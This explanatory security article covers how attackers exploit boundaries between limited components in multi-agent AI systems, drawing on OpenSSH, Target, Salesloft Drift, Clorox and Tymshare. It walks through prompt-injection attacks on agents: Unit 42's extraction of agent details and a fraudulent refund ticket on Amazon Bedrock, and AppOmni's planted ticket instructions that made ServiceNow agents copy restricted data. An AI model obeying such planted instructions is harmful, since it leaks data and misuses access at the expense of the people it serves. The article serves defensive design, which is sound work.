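# How attackers exploit the boundaries between narrowly scoped AI components

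## How systems are divided into limited components, and what passes between them

A multi-agent AI system is a group of language models that work on a task together, each with its own instructions, tools and share of the data. Designers often limit each model's access so that an attacker who gains control of one can do only limited harm. The practice is much older than AI. Operating systems, banks and armies also split their work among components and try to give each only the access its job requires. A component is any part of a system with its own bounded access, such as a program, a department, a company in a supply chain or an AI agent. Components still have to cooperate, so every divided system has boundaries, the interfaces where one component passes tasks, data or authority to another. Attackers can exploit those boundaries even when no single component holds much worth stealing.

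### Least privilege

The principle of least privilege, the rule behind such divisions, has been standard since Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed it among eight design principles in 1975. It means that every program and every user should get the smallest set of access rights needed to do its job. The military "need-to-know" rule applies the same idea to people. At an airline, for example, a reservation agent can book and cancel seats for passengers the agent can name, but only the boarding agent can print the full passenger list. If the police ask the reservation desk for that list, the request has to go to a manager.

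Saltzer and Schroeder argued that least privilege limits the damage from an accident or error, reduces the number of privileged programs that can interact in unintended ways, and leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. Security engineers now call the harm that can follow from the compromise of one component its blast radius. Least privilege is mostly a way to shrink the blast radius, since some break-ins will succeed.

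### OpenSSH before and after the split

OpenSSH, the free software that administrators use to log in to remote machines, is a good example because its developers split a working program in two and documented what changed. The server program, sshd, has to accept connections from strangers. It also has to sign messages with the machine's private key, check passwords, and open terminals for users, which only root, the Unix account with access to everything, may do. In the original design, one process per connection did all of this with root's powers from start to finish, so a programming error anywhere in it could let someone who had not logged in take control of the whole machine.

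*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes the alternative, called privilege separation. One process handles all the network traffic. It runs under an otherwise unused account and can access only an empty directory. A second process, the monitor, keeps root privileges. To perform a privileged operation, the first process sends a request to the monitor, which checks it against a short table of what is allowed at that stage of the login. Some requests are valid only once, and any invalid request makes the monitor shut down.

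Which requests the monitor accepts matters as much as how the program is split. For instance, the network-facing process can get a signature that the monitor makes with the machine's private key, but not the key itself. It can also submit a password and learn whether it was right, without being able to read the password database.

Under the old design, an attacker who broke in before login gained root access, but under the new one they control only a process that cannot open any useful files. Provos and colleagues acknowledged that the intruder could still connect to nearby machines that trust the server's address, gather some information about the system, use up its memory and processor time, or send the monitor malformed requests in the hope of finding a bug in it. An intruder who exploits a bug after logging in gains no rights beyond those of the account they had already logged in to.

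Provos and colleagues reviewed five security flaws in OpenSSH and concluded that the split would have contained all of them, including one in an outside compression library that no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found. They changed about 950 of 44,000 existing lines, added roughly 3,000, and measured no significant slowdown. Counting libraries, about 68% of the code now ran without special privilege, so if bugs are spread evenly, around two thirds of future ones would give an attacker no extra privileges. They called this a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and a single bug in the remaining third could still compromise the whole system.

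Two decades later, the security company Qualys found such a bug, a timing flaw in the part of sshd that runs with full privileges (*regreSSHion*, 2024). It let an attacker take over common Linux systems as root without logging in. Against a 32-bit test machine, the attack took six to eight hours on average. OpenSSH's developers had fixed the same flaw after a report in 2006, but accidentally reintroduced it in October 2020. Privilege separation did not help because the flaw was in the privileged part.

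OpenSSH's developers have continued to divide the server into smaller parts. OpenSSH's *README.privsep* describes the original split as mandatory, and Damien Miller (2024), in *Splitting sshd*, announced a further division, with the eventual aim of putting all privileged code in a separate program. OpenSSH (2025) moved the login code into its own program, so that the part most exposed to strangers shares no memory with the code that runs the rest of the connection. OpenSSH (2026) introduced stricter validation of the data that the separated processes pass to each other, to harden the server against an attacker who already controls one of them. The developers were still tightening the boundary more than twenty years after the original split, in software that Qualys counts among the most secure in the world.

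### Agents, tools and handoffs

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools and act on the results. A tool is an ordinary software function that might, for example, search a database, send an email or issue a payment. The developer gives the model a description of each tool. The model writes a call to one of them, and a surrounding program executes the call and returns the result to the model as text. The model and program repeat this until the task is finished. Willison, in *OpenAI Agents SDK*, describes an agent in OpenAI's programming library as a language model configured with a system prompt (its standing instructions) and access to specific tools. Two agents can therefore run on the same model and differ only in their instructions and tools.

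A specialist is an agent limited to one kind of task and the tools for it. An orchestrator is the agent that divides up a task, chooses which specialist acts next and reads their reports. Developers can connect the two in more than one way. In Willison's example, a triage agent passes a customer to a billing or refund agent, which then takes over. OpenAI's library calls this a handoff. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* also describes calling an agent as a tool, where the main agent sends a specialist a piece of work, gets an answer back and stays responsible for the final reply. For security purposes, both are handoffs because each passes a task, data or authority from one component to another. They differ in which agent has control afterwards, and often in how much of the conversation is passed on.

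The connections form a few common shapes. In a star, each specialist communicates only with the orchestrator. In a chain, each agent works on the previous agent's output; for example, one agent plans a program, another writes it and a third tests it. A tree is a star whose specialists have specialists of their own. In a mesh, or complete network, any agent can write to any other. As a system gains agents, the number of boundaries grows much faster in a mesh than in a star. A star of ten agents has 18 one-way links (nine specialists, two directions each), while a mesh of ten has 90.

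A star network has fewer links to check, but it sends everything through one agent. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in general terms that any mechanism many users share is a potential path for information between them, and an orchestrator is such a mechanism. In *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat the network's shape as determining how far an attacker's influence can travel and which agents become important intermediaries.

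Developers often divide systems this way mainly for reasons other than security. OpenAI advises developers to give each specialist a narrow job and to split only where the next step needs different instructions, tools or policy. Strands Agents, another library for building agents, recommends specialists because they make a system easier to maintain and because tailored instructions improve performance. A boundary drawn for those reasons may stop an intruder, but perhaps no one has checked that it does.

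Messages between agents also differ from those in OpenSSH. A request to the OpenSSH monitor has a numbered type, a fixed format and a place in a permitted sequence. Agents can exchange messages with fixed fields too, but much of what they send each other is free text, for which no table of valid requests exists. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object, and they noted that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. An operating system can identify which process made a call, but when an orchestrator receives a paragraph that another agent wrote after reading a stranger's email, it is much less clear whose request it is.

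### Indirect prompt injection

An intruder in sshd needs a programming error to get in. An attacker can often take over an agent without one.

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any tool results, such as web pages, documents or emails, as a single sequence of text. Markers may show which part is which, but the model processes all the parts in the same way, and nothing in that process guarantees that it will treat a sentence in an email purely as information. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that an agent will later read, and the agent follows them. The attack is called indirect because the attacker doesn't need access to the agent, only a place to write something it will read, such as a product review, a calendar invitation or a code comment. Developers train models to disregard such instructions, which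 lowers the odds of success, but this learned tendency is a much weaker protection than the separation an operating system enforces between two processes.

An attacker who succeeds against an agent can use whatever that agent can use. This is the argument for giving outsiders' text to an agent that has no dangerous tools and only reads and summarises. But the agent's summary passes to other parts of the system and can carry the attack with it. In Yang and colleagues' running example, outside content enters a system, trusted agents relay it, and it reaches an agent that can run code or send email. Each step may look valid on its own, so the violation is visible only to someone who traces the content back through all of them.

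### A customer-service system

Suppose an online shop handles complaints with four agents, arranged as a star.

| Component | Tools | Data it sees |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket reader | Open a new ticket; send a summary to the orchestrator | The ticket and its attachments, which anyone may have written |
| Records agent | Look up a customer's account; add a note to it | Names, addresses, orders, earlier notes |
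| Refund agent | Refund an order, up to $200 | The order number, amount and reason in the request |
| Orchestrator | Call the records agent and the refund agent; reply to the ticket's sender | The reports of all three specialists |

Drawn as a graph, with an arrow for everything that one party writes and another reads, the system looks like this:

```

records agent

^     |

question |     | account details

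|     v
anyone --ticket--> ticket reader --summary--> orchestrator --reply--> ticket's sender

|     ^
                                 refund request |     | confirmation

v     |

refund agent
```

In an ordinary case, a customer writes that the shop has charged her twice. The ticket reader summarises the complaint, and the orchestrator queries the records agent about the order. Once the records agent confirms the double charge, the orchestrator requests a refund and replies to the customer.

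This design follows the principle of least privilege reasonably well. The only agent that reads text from strangers cannot see accounts or spend money. The refund agent never opens tickets. The orchestrator communicates with every other agent but has no direct access to accounts or money. A reviewer who examined what each agent could do with its own tools, one agent at a time, would be reassured.

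### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* distinguishes permission from authority. Permission is what a program may do to the objects it can access directly. Authority is everything it can bring about, whether directly or through its permitted dealings with other programs. In the paper's example, a program called Alice may read a certain file and another called Bob may not. If Alice may talk to Bob and sends him copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file even though his permissions have not changed. Alan Karp gave an everyday example in the mailing-list discussion that began with Nicol's *Permity* (2026). A web server shows a home page to anyone who asks, but only the administrator and the server have permission to read the file that holds it. An analysis of permissions alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the file is a safe place for secrets.

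Saltzer and Schroeder had already seen part of the difficulty. They wrote that finding out whether a user named O'Hara could reach file X means checking whether O'Hara has access now, whether he can change the list of who has access, whether he can change who may change that list, and so on. Miller and Shapiro also take into account how the other programs behave. They remark that it is unclear whether least privilege should mean least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous.

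The customer-service system shows how large it can be. Write $P(c)$ for the set of actions that component $c$ can perform with its own tools, and say that $d$ is reachable from $c$ if one can get from $c$ to $d$ along the arrows of the graph. Then an upper limit on the authority of $c$ is

$$A(c) = \bigcup_{d \text{ reachable from } c} P(d),$$

where $c$ counts as reachable from itself. For the ticket reader, $P$ contains two harmless actions. But the orchestrator reads its summaries, and the records agent and the refund agent read what the orchestrator writes, so $A$ contains every action in the table: looking up any account, altering its notes, paying out refunds, and sending text to whoever wrote the ticket. The last of these turns access to the accounts into a way of getting their contents out. The author of the ticket, who has permission to do nothing except submit it, has the same upper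 limit.

The other three agents can reach everything except the ticket reader's two harmless actions, because the records agent and the refund agent both report to the orchestrator, which can call either of them. By this measure, every agent can still reach both the accounts and the money, even though the shop's work is divided among four agents.

This bound deliberately assumes the worst case, in which every component will pass on anything and follow any instruction in its input. Miller and Shapiro say that a bound of this kind can give a reliable "no" or a "maybe". A more precise answer requires facts about how particular components behave. For example, if the refund tool contains ordinary code that pays only to the card used for the order, no text that any agent reads or writes can make the tool send money to a different card, so the attacker has less authority than in the worst case.

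It is much harder to count an agent's good judgment as a safeguard. Karp pointed out in the same discussion that a program's authority changes when the program it calls starts behaving differently, even if every permission stays the same. Conventional software starts behaving differently when somebody changes the code, but a language model can do so from one ticket to the next, because its behavior depends on what it has just read. Even if the orchestrator usually requests only refunds that the records support, a designer cannot rely on that as they can on a limit in the refund tool's code.

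Dividing a system can still help protect it, because the attacker's text has to make it into the ticket reader's summary and then cause the orchestrator to act, and it may fail at either step. How often it fails has to be measured. Yang and colleagues caution that the same architecture may raise or lower the risk depending on the models, the roles and what the designer wants to protect.

An attacker who wants the shop's money will probably start at the ticket reader, since anyone can write to it, and then has two boundaries to cross. One way to cross them is to get a more privileged component to misuse its legitimate access, which makes it what security researchers call a confused deputy. Information can also gain trust as it passes between components, so that a stranger's unproven claim reaches the refund agent looking like a fact the shop has established. Sometimes two components interpret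 the same message differently, and the attacker can get one to approve a harmless meaning while the other acts on a harmful one. The attacker can also split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests and spread them across several components, so that none handles enough of the task to recognise it.

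## Entering at the weakest component and moving on

Security engineers call it lateral movement when an intruder enters at an exposed component, such as the shop's ticket reader, and works inwards from there. A component's safety therefore depends on every route that leads to it, including routes that start in another company.

### How likely a route is to succeed

Suppose the online shop adds a payments agent that can make bank transfers of any size. An attacker could reach it in three ways. They could try to plant text where the agent will read it directly, such as in the reference line of an incoming payment. They could take over the refund agent, which asks the payments agent to handle refunds above the refund agent's $200 limit. Or they could break into a supplier whose billing software sends invoices to the payments agent.

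To succeed on a route, the attacker has to get into its first component and then pass every boundary along the way. If $e$ is the chance of entry and $b_1, \dots, b_k$ are the chances of passing each boundary, the route succeeds with probability

$$s = e \times b_1 \times b_2 \times \dots \times b_k.$$

An attacker who can try every route fails only if all of them fail. If the routes succeed or fail independently of each other, the attacker's overall chance is

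$$P = 1 - (1 - s_1)(1 - s_2)\cdots(1 - s_n).$$

Suppose the direct attack works 1% of the time and the supplier route works 2% of the time. An attacker can take over the refund agent 20% of the time, and the payments agent then accepts a fraudulent request from it 30% of the time, so this route succeeds 6% of the time. With these invented numbers, the repairs most worth making are on the refund route.

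| Change to the system | Direct | Through the refund agent | Through the supplier | Any route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 20% × 30% = 6% | 2% | 8.8% |
| Direct attack made ten times harder | 0.1% | 6% | 2% | 8.0% |
| Payments agent half as likely to accept a bad request from the refund agent | 1% | 20% × 15% = 3% | 2% | 5.9% |
| A check in the payment tool that blocks half of all fraudulent transfers | 0.5% | 3% | 1% | 4.5% |

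Making the payments agent ten times harder to attack directly, which is where the team responsible for it would naturally start, lowers the attacker's overall chance of success by less than one percentage point. Halving the crossing chance on the refund route lowers it by almost three. If the attacker can try only one route, they will choose the refund agent, and the work on the direct route will make no difference. The check in the payment tool lowers the attacker's chance the most in this example because every route has to pass it.

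The figures are for one attempt at each route. If nobody notices the failures and the rounds are independent, an attacker with an 8.8% chance per round has a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in ten rounds. Detecting failed attempts therefore matters a good deal, even when they do no harm themselves.

Network engineers have done this kind of calculation for years. In *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, Singhal and Ou (2011) graphed all the ways an intruder could combine flaws to get further into a company's network, then combined the likelihoods of the steps along the graph to estimate the overall risk. How far an intruder can get from a given starting point depends on the network's layout, the placement of its firewalls and the flaws in its machines and protocols, according to NIST's *Measuring Security Risk in Enterprise Networks*. Engineers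 can list most of these, but the chance that one language model will follow another's bad request is harder to estimate.

### Agents that fail together

The formula for a single route is exact if each crossing chance assumes the attacker has already got through the earlier steps. A designer is more likely to test each agent separately and multiply the results, which is correct only if the chance of getting past each agent doesn't depend on whether the attacker got past the earlier ones.

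It is doubtful that the agents fail independently when they all run on one model. Wording that made the refund agent follow a planted instruction has already worked on the model behind the payments agent. In the worst case, every attack that takes over the refund agent also gets past the payments agent. The refund route then succeeds 20% of the time instead of 6%, and the attacker's overall chance of success rises from 8.8% to 22%. The payments agent adds no protection on that route, even though it resisted 70% of attacks when tested alone.

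Dependence between routes instead lowers the attacker's overall chance of success. If the routes tend to succeed on the same occasions, trying several of them gains the attacker little, and the overall chance can fall as low as 6%, the chance for the likeliest route alone. Routes that all run through one orchestrator tend to behave like this. The figure that assumes independence may therefore be too high or too low, and a designer who relies on it should know which kind of dependence the system has. The more dangerous error is to count several agents on one model as separate obstacles, because that makes the figure too low.

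### Target, 2013

In late 2013, thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target after entering through one of its smaller contractors. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the theft from press reports and expert analyses, so some details are unconfirmed.

At least two months before the theft, the attackers apparently emailed malware to Fazio Mechanical Services, a heating and refrigeration firm in Pennsylvania, and stole the credentials it used to log in to Target's network. Fazio reportedly relied on a free anti-malware program that did not scan in real time. In *Statement on Target data breach by HVAC vendor Fazio Mechanical Services*, published by the blogger Dissent (2014), Fazio said it did not monitor or control Target's heating or refrigeration remotely, and that its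 connection was only for billing, contracts and project management. By that account, Fazio's role was narrow and had no obvious connection to customers' cards.

The attackers first got into Target's network on November 12. Between November 15 and 28 they tested their malware on a small number of cash registers, and by November 30 they had infected most of them. The malware copied card details from a register's memory, where they were briefly unencrypted before the register sent them for processing. The attackers installed more software on an internal server and, from December 2, used it to send the stolen data to servers outside the company for about two weeks. Target learned of the theft from the Department of Justice on December 12. The attackers had also taken names, addresses and other personal details of up to 70 million customers.

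The committee's staff could not establish how the intruders got from a contractor's account to the registers. A former member of Target's security team thought the billing portal was probably not fully isolated from the rest of the network. Outside analysts suspected the attackers had then used a default account belonging to management software.

There is better evidence about how open the network was. Days after the breach, Target hired Verizon to probe its network, and KrebsOnSecurity (2015) obtained an internal report of the results. Target would neither confirm nor deny that the report was authentic. Once inside, Verizon's testers found “no controls limiting their access to any system”, including cash registers. They broke into a deli scale and used it to communicate with registers in a different store. They also found weak and default passwords and a file of valid credentials stored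 on several servers. Within a week, they had cracked 86% of the roughly 547,000 passwords they collected.

Verizon also tested Target from the internet in February 2014 and couldn't get control of any of the systems it tried. Target had been fixing problems by then, so the two tests aren't directly comparable. Still, the results fit the pattern in the table above, where a strong outer defence does little to stop an attacker who starts with somebody else's valid password.

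### What segmentation should have stopped

Segmentation means dividing a network into zones, with firewalls that allow only the connections each zone needs. Neither a billing server nor a deli scale needs to connect to a cash register. If Target's firewalls had blocked such connections, the contractor's password would have given the thieves access to the billing system and perhaps little else. Verizon recommended that only employees who directly manage critical systems be able to reach the parts of the network that contain them.

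The effect is greatest for a company with many suppliers. Suppose it has 100, each with a 1% chance of losing its credentials to an attacker in a given year. If any stolen credential is enough to reach the registers, and the suppliers' losses are independent, the company has a 63% chance of a serious breach that year. If segmentation stops nine out of ten such intruders, again independently, the chance falls to just under 10%. Segmentation is also within the company's control, since it runs the boundary between the suppliers' accounts and its own registers but can hardly make 100 other firms secure.

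Segmentation would not have closed every route. Some machine must have access to the registers to update them, and an intruder who controls that machine can use the permitted connection. Verizon's testers obtained an administrator account with power over the whole internal network. Firewalls between zones may do little against someone with such an account unless the zones also have separate administrators and passwords.

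Target had passed an audit against the payment card industry's security standards in September 2013. Those standards required a second proof of identity, besides a password, for remote access to the payment network. The billing system was not technically part of that network, and Target rarely asked minor contractors for the second proof. The rule protected the component that held the valuable data, but not the route the thieves seem to have taken to it.

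The committee's staff also identified points where Target could have interrupted the theft. Target's detection software raised urgent alerts each time the attackers installed the program for moving data out, but nobody acted on them. The "kill chain" in the report's title is a framework from researchers at Lockheed Martin, who argued that an attacker must complete every step of an intrusion while a defender needs to break only one. This is true of any single route, because blocking one step reduces the chance of completing that route to zero, but one good barrier doesn't protect the system if the attacker has another route that avoids it.

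### Salesloft Drift, 2025

In August 2025, attackers used access stored by Drift, an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites, to copy data from hundreds of those businesses. Many of them had connected Drift, which is owned by the sales-software company Salesloft, to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, so that Drift could read and write there. Such a connection usually depends on an OAuth token, a string of characters that a service issues to let another program use an account without its password. Unless the service imposes further checks, anyone with a copy of the token can use it too.

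Salesloft posted the findings of Mandiant, the security firm that investigated the breach for it, on Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. The attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where it kept its code, between March and June 2025. They downloaded code, added a guest user and explored the company's systems. They then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software. CyberScoop noted in September that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account.

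From August 8 to 18 the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce accounts. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, judged that the attackers mainly wanted credentials, because they searched the stolen data for passwords and for keys to other cloud services. Such credentials could let them move into other systems. The attackers also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

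Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, described its own breach in detail. The attackers logged in to its Salesforce account on August 12 and spent several days learning what the account held and how many requests they could make. On August 17 they copied the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the record of the export job. Salesforce and Salesloft did not notify Cloudflare until August 23. Customers sometimes paste passwords or log files into support requests, and when Cloudflare searched the stolen text it found 104 access tokens for its own services. It replaced them all and found no sign that anyone had misused them.

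The attackers took the chatbot's credentials from the system that stored them, so they needed neither prompt injection nor a flaw in Salesforce. Salesforce received valid tokens and gave whoever presented them Drift's usual access. A designer who considers only how an agent could be manipulated will miss this route.

Okta, which sells login and identity software, also used Drift, and the attackers tried a stolen token on its Salesforce account. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), the attempt failed because Okta had set Salesforce to accept connections only from approved network addresses. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as a real attack is likely to offer, because the same campaign used the same kind of token against the same service, and one added condition at the boundary stopped it. Okta has its own security products to sell, but it credits a Salesforce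 setting. It also recommends binding each token cryptographically to the program that requested it, so a copy won't work on an attacker's machine.

The separation between Salesloft's own systems also seems to have helped. Mandiant found only limited exploration in the main Salesloft application and confirmed that the application was technically separate from Drift. This protected the main application but not Drift's customers, whose tokens were on the Drift side.

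*First Drift, now Gainsight* (Okta, 2025) describes attackers stealing tokens from Gainsight, another company whose software connects to Salesforce, from late October 2025. A similar theft followed in June 2026 at Klue, a market-intelligence company. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) reports that the attackers apparently got in with an unused but still working credential, which Klue had created to prototype an integration it later abandoned. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) counted at least five security companies among the victims. Sources disagree about who was responsible. Huntress, one of the victims, pointed to a new extortion group called Icarus, while *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (SC Media, 2026) attributes all three thefts to the group ShinyHunters.

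### Finding and reaching a chosen agent

An attacker in a multi-agent system may be able to find targets just by asking, whereas an intruder in a company network has to search for the machines worth attacking. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* in April 2026. It shows how this works on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building teams of agents.

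Bedrock calls its orchestrator a supervisor and its specialists collaborators. In one mode, every request goes to the supervisor, which divides up the work. In the other, a router sends simple requests straight to a collaborator and complicated ones to the supervisor.

Unit 42 attacked a sample application that Amazon publishes for training. It has a supervisor agent and three specialists, one each for forecasting energy use, advising on solar panels and managing peak demand. The attacker was an ordinary user of the chatbot, so entry was effectively certain. All the agents ran on the same Amazon model with Bedrock's default instructions, and Unit 42 left Bedrock's protections against malicious input off.

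Unit 42 began the attack by finding out which mode the application was in. The default instructions for the router and the supervisor differ in recognisable ways, so the team wrote a request that would produce a different reply from each.

Unit 42 next had to learn which specialists existed. It sent a request too broad for any single specialist, so the request reached the supervisor in either mode. The supervisor's instructions barred it from revealing the names of agents or details of their tools, so Unit 42 instead asked for a general description of the help each agent could provide. The answers left out the exact names but made each specialist's job clear.

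Unit 42 needed only those descriptions to direct a message to a specialist. It described the intended recipient and asked the supervisor to pass the message on word for word when the supervisor handled everything. If the system had a router, Unit 42 made the message look like a routine request in that specialist's field, and the router delivered it. The narrow job descriptions that help an orchestrator assign work to the right agent also helped the attacker choose a target.

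Unit 42 used this to get the solar agent to paraphrase its own instructions and the peak-demand agent to describe its tools, including their inputs and outputs. It also got the solar agent to open a fraudulent support ticket granting the attacker a refund and free credits. That agent was supposed to open tickets only for solar panel problems it could not resolve, but the log shows that it called the tool with exactly the content the attacker supplied. No money moved because this was a demonstration. In a real company, the damage would depend on what the person or agent who read the ticket did next.

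Unit 42 found no flaw in Bedrock itself, and either of two built-in protections stopped the attacks. The first is a guardrail, a filter that checks text for signs of a prompt attack and works separately from the agents' instructions. When switched on, it blocked every attack Unit 42 had demonstrated. The second is a pre-processing step, in which a model classifies each request before it reaches the supervisor. Amazon's default version of this step also blocks the attacks. By contrast, the supervisor's instruction to keep the other agents' details private failed against a politely worded question.

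This is good evidence that developers should turn the protections on, but weaker evidence of how much they help, because Unit 42 designed its attacks for a system without them and reported demonstrations rather than success rates. An attacker who knew about the filter would presumably reword the request and try again. Unit 42 also recommends several other layers of defense, including tools that check their own inputs and agents with as few privileges as possible.

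An intruder may not need the supervisor's help if the compromised agent has broad privileges. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* summarises another Unit 42 finding from April 2026, about Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents. AgentCore's starter toolkit automatically gave each agent permissions that covered the whole cloud account, so any agent could read and alter every other agent's memory and call any other agent directly. Amazon responded that nobody should use those automatic permissions in a production system. If a developer kept them, an intruder who compromised the least important agent could reach all the others, much as in Target's network.

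## Getting a more privileged component to act

The shop's ticket reader can't issue refunds, but the refund agent can. An attacker who controls the ticket reader may therefore try to get the refund agent to issue refunds for them, making it a confused deputy. Removing unnecessary permissions doesn't solve the problem, because a confused deputy does its damage with access it needs for its job.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

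The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, published in 1988. It describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Hardy calls it a "nearly true story", with inessential details changed.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file where it should write debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on which language features people used, in a file in a system directory called SYSX. So that it could update this file, Tymshare's engineers had given the compiler permission to write to any file in SYSX, which also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission,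 and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

No part of the system malfunctioned. Hardy points out that the code for writing debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when the engineers gave the compiler its extra permission. To notice the problem, the engineers would have had to check every case where the compiler wrote a file.

Restricting the compiler to the customer's own directory would protect the billing file, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Blocking writes to the billing file by name would leave the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

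A stricter access list doesn't solve the problem either. An access list records which users and programs may use a file. Suppose the engineers had applied least privilege and let the compiler write only to the statistics file. The bills would be safe, but a customer could still name the statistics file as the destination for debugging output, and the operating system would let the compiler overwrite the statistics. Least privilege reduces the damage a customer can do but can't eliminate it, because the compiler needs some authority that the customer lacks.

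Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources. It used Tymshare's authority to write statistics and the customer's to write debugging output, but it could not specify to the operating system which one to use. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between the two, but some programs turned out to need more than two, and things other than files also needed protection.

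### Capabilities

Hardy's preferred solution was a capability, an access right that also identifies the thing it gives access to. A car key works in roughly the same way. When a driver hands a valet the key to one car, the key both identifies the car to fetch and lets the valet drive it. If the valet instead has a master key and fetches whichever car people describe, anyone can get somebody else's car by describing it.

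With capabilities, Tymshare would give the compiler one for the statistics file, and the customer's request would include another for the debugging output. The compiler would use each for its intended purpose. A customer without a capability for the billing file couldn't supply one, and typing the file's name wouldn't work because the compiler would no longer open files by name. *The Confused Deputy*, a University of Texas at Austin lecture on Hardy's problem, gives a modern version. A separate launcher program with little authority of its own opens the output file and passes the compiler a file descriptor, a number that refers to an open file.

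The shop could use the same idea. Its refund agent can refund any order, and the orchestrator tells it which one by number, so a ticket that causes the orchestrator to pass on the wrong number can trigger a refund on a stranger's order. The refund agent could instead require a capability that the shop's website issues when a logged-in customer opens a ticket about an order, and that is valid only for that order. No wording in the ticket could then redirect the refund to a different order. The customer could still lie about their own order, because a capability limits what a request can affect but doesn't verify the reasons given for it.

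### Clorox and its help desk

A company's help desk is a deputy staffed by people. They can reset almost any employee's password, and many callers are locked out of their accounts, so they can't prove who they are by logging in. An attacker who persuades the staff to reset an employee's password gains access to everything that employee's account can reach.

Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, sued its contractor Cognizant in July 2025 over a cyberattack two years earlier. Cognizant had run Clorox's service desk since 2013, according to TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* goes through the calls in the court documents one by one. Those documents give Clorox's side of the dispute, which no court had decided by March 2026.

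Clorox says its rules required the desk to verify callers with a tool called MyID or, if that was unavailable, to ask for their username and manager's name. On August 11, 2023, it alleges, a criminal posing as an employee asked the desk to reset the employee's password for Okta, which is used to log in to company systems. The worker asked the caller to connect to Clorox's private network first. “I don’t have a password, so I can’t connect,” the caller answered, in a transcript from the lawsuit that Insurance Journal (2025) quoted. The worker then reset both passwords without checking who was calling.

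Clorox alleges that over three calls that day, the desk also reset the employee's second login factor twice, reset the Okta credentials again, and changed the phone number that received login codes. It didn't send the emails that should have told the employee and their manager about the password reset. The intruder used the account to learn about the company and chose a second target, an employee in IT security. Two more calls to the desk gave the intruder access to that employee's account, which had special privileges on the network.

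Clorox says it detected the intrusion after three hours but still had to take its systems offline and pause manufacturing. It claims $380 million in damages. Cognizant replied that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity and had reasonably performed the "narrow scope of help desk services" Clorox hired it for. It also blamed the damage on Clorox's poor defences.

Cognizant's job may well have been narrow, but the desk had broad authority, which the judge seems to have recognised. *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*, a note on the ruling by the law firm Hunton, says the court considered password and login resets critical security functions, not low-level administrative work. Atkins (2026), in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*, reported that the judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit continue. At this stage a court asks only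 whether the allegations, if true, would support the claims.

If Clorox's account is right, the desk skipped its check, whereas Tymshare's operating system had carried out its own. But Clorox's login system then worked as intended, letting the intruder in after receiving a correct password and a valid second factor. Companies require a second factor so that a stolen password isn't enough, but this desk could replace both, so an attacker only had to persuade the desk to get past them.

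The missing emails may have mattered as much as the missing questions. An outsider can often learn the name of an employee's manager, but an email to the manager would have alerted someone who could ask the employee whether they had wanted the reset.

### ServiceNow, 2025

AppOmni, which sells security tools for business software and AI agents, found a confused deputy in ServiceNow's Now Assist. ServiceNow's platform handles IT tickets and other office work, and Now Assist adds AI agents to it. AppOmni's researcher, Aaron Costello, set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents so that only an administrator could use them. One read tickets and summarised them. The other could read, create and update many kinds of record, including tickets. Costello also created an ordinary user who could open tickets but not read anyone else's. The attack then had five steps:

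1. The ordinary user opened a ticket with instructions in its description. They told any agent reading the ticket to copy the text of a different, restricted ticket into this one before continuing, and to find another agent to help if it couldn't do so itself.
2. The administrator used the summarising agent on the ticket. The agent read the planted instructions and followed them.
3. The summarising agent couldn't update records, so an orchestrator working in the background searched for an agent that could, and found the record-management agent.
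4. The record-management agent read the restricted ticket and copied its text into the ordinary user's ticket. The platform allowed this because both agents were running with the administrator's access.
5. The ordinary user opened their own ticket and read the restricted text.

The agent wrote the data somewhere the attacker could already read, so the attacker didn't need a tool for sending it out of the company. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and, where email was enabled, to send information out by email. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during all of these tests.

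Step 3 depended on three default settings. Now Assist's default language model supported agent discovery, which lets agents find one another. Agents published to the same channel, such as a chat assistant, automatically joined one team. Each published agent was discoverable by the rest of its team. An administrator could therefore connect a harmless agent to a powerful one without deciding to.

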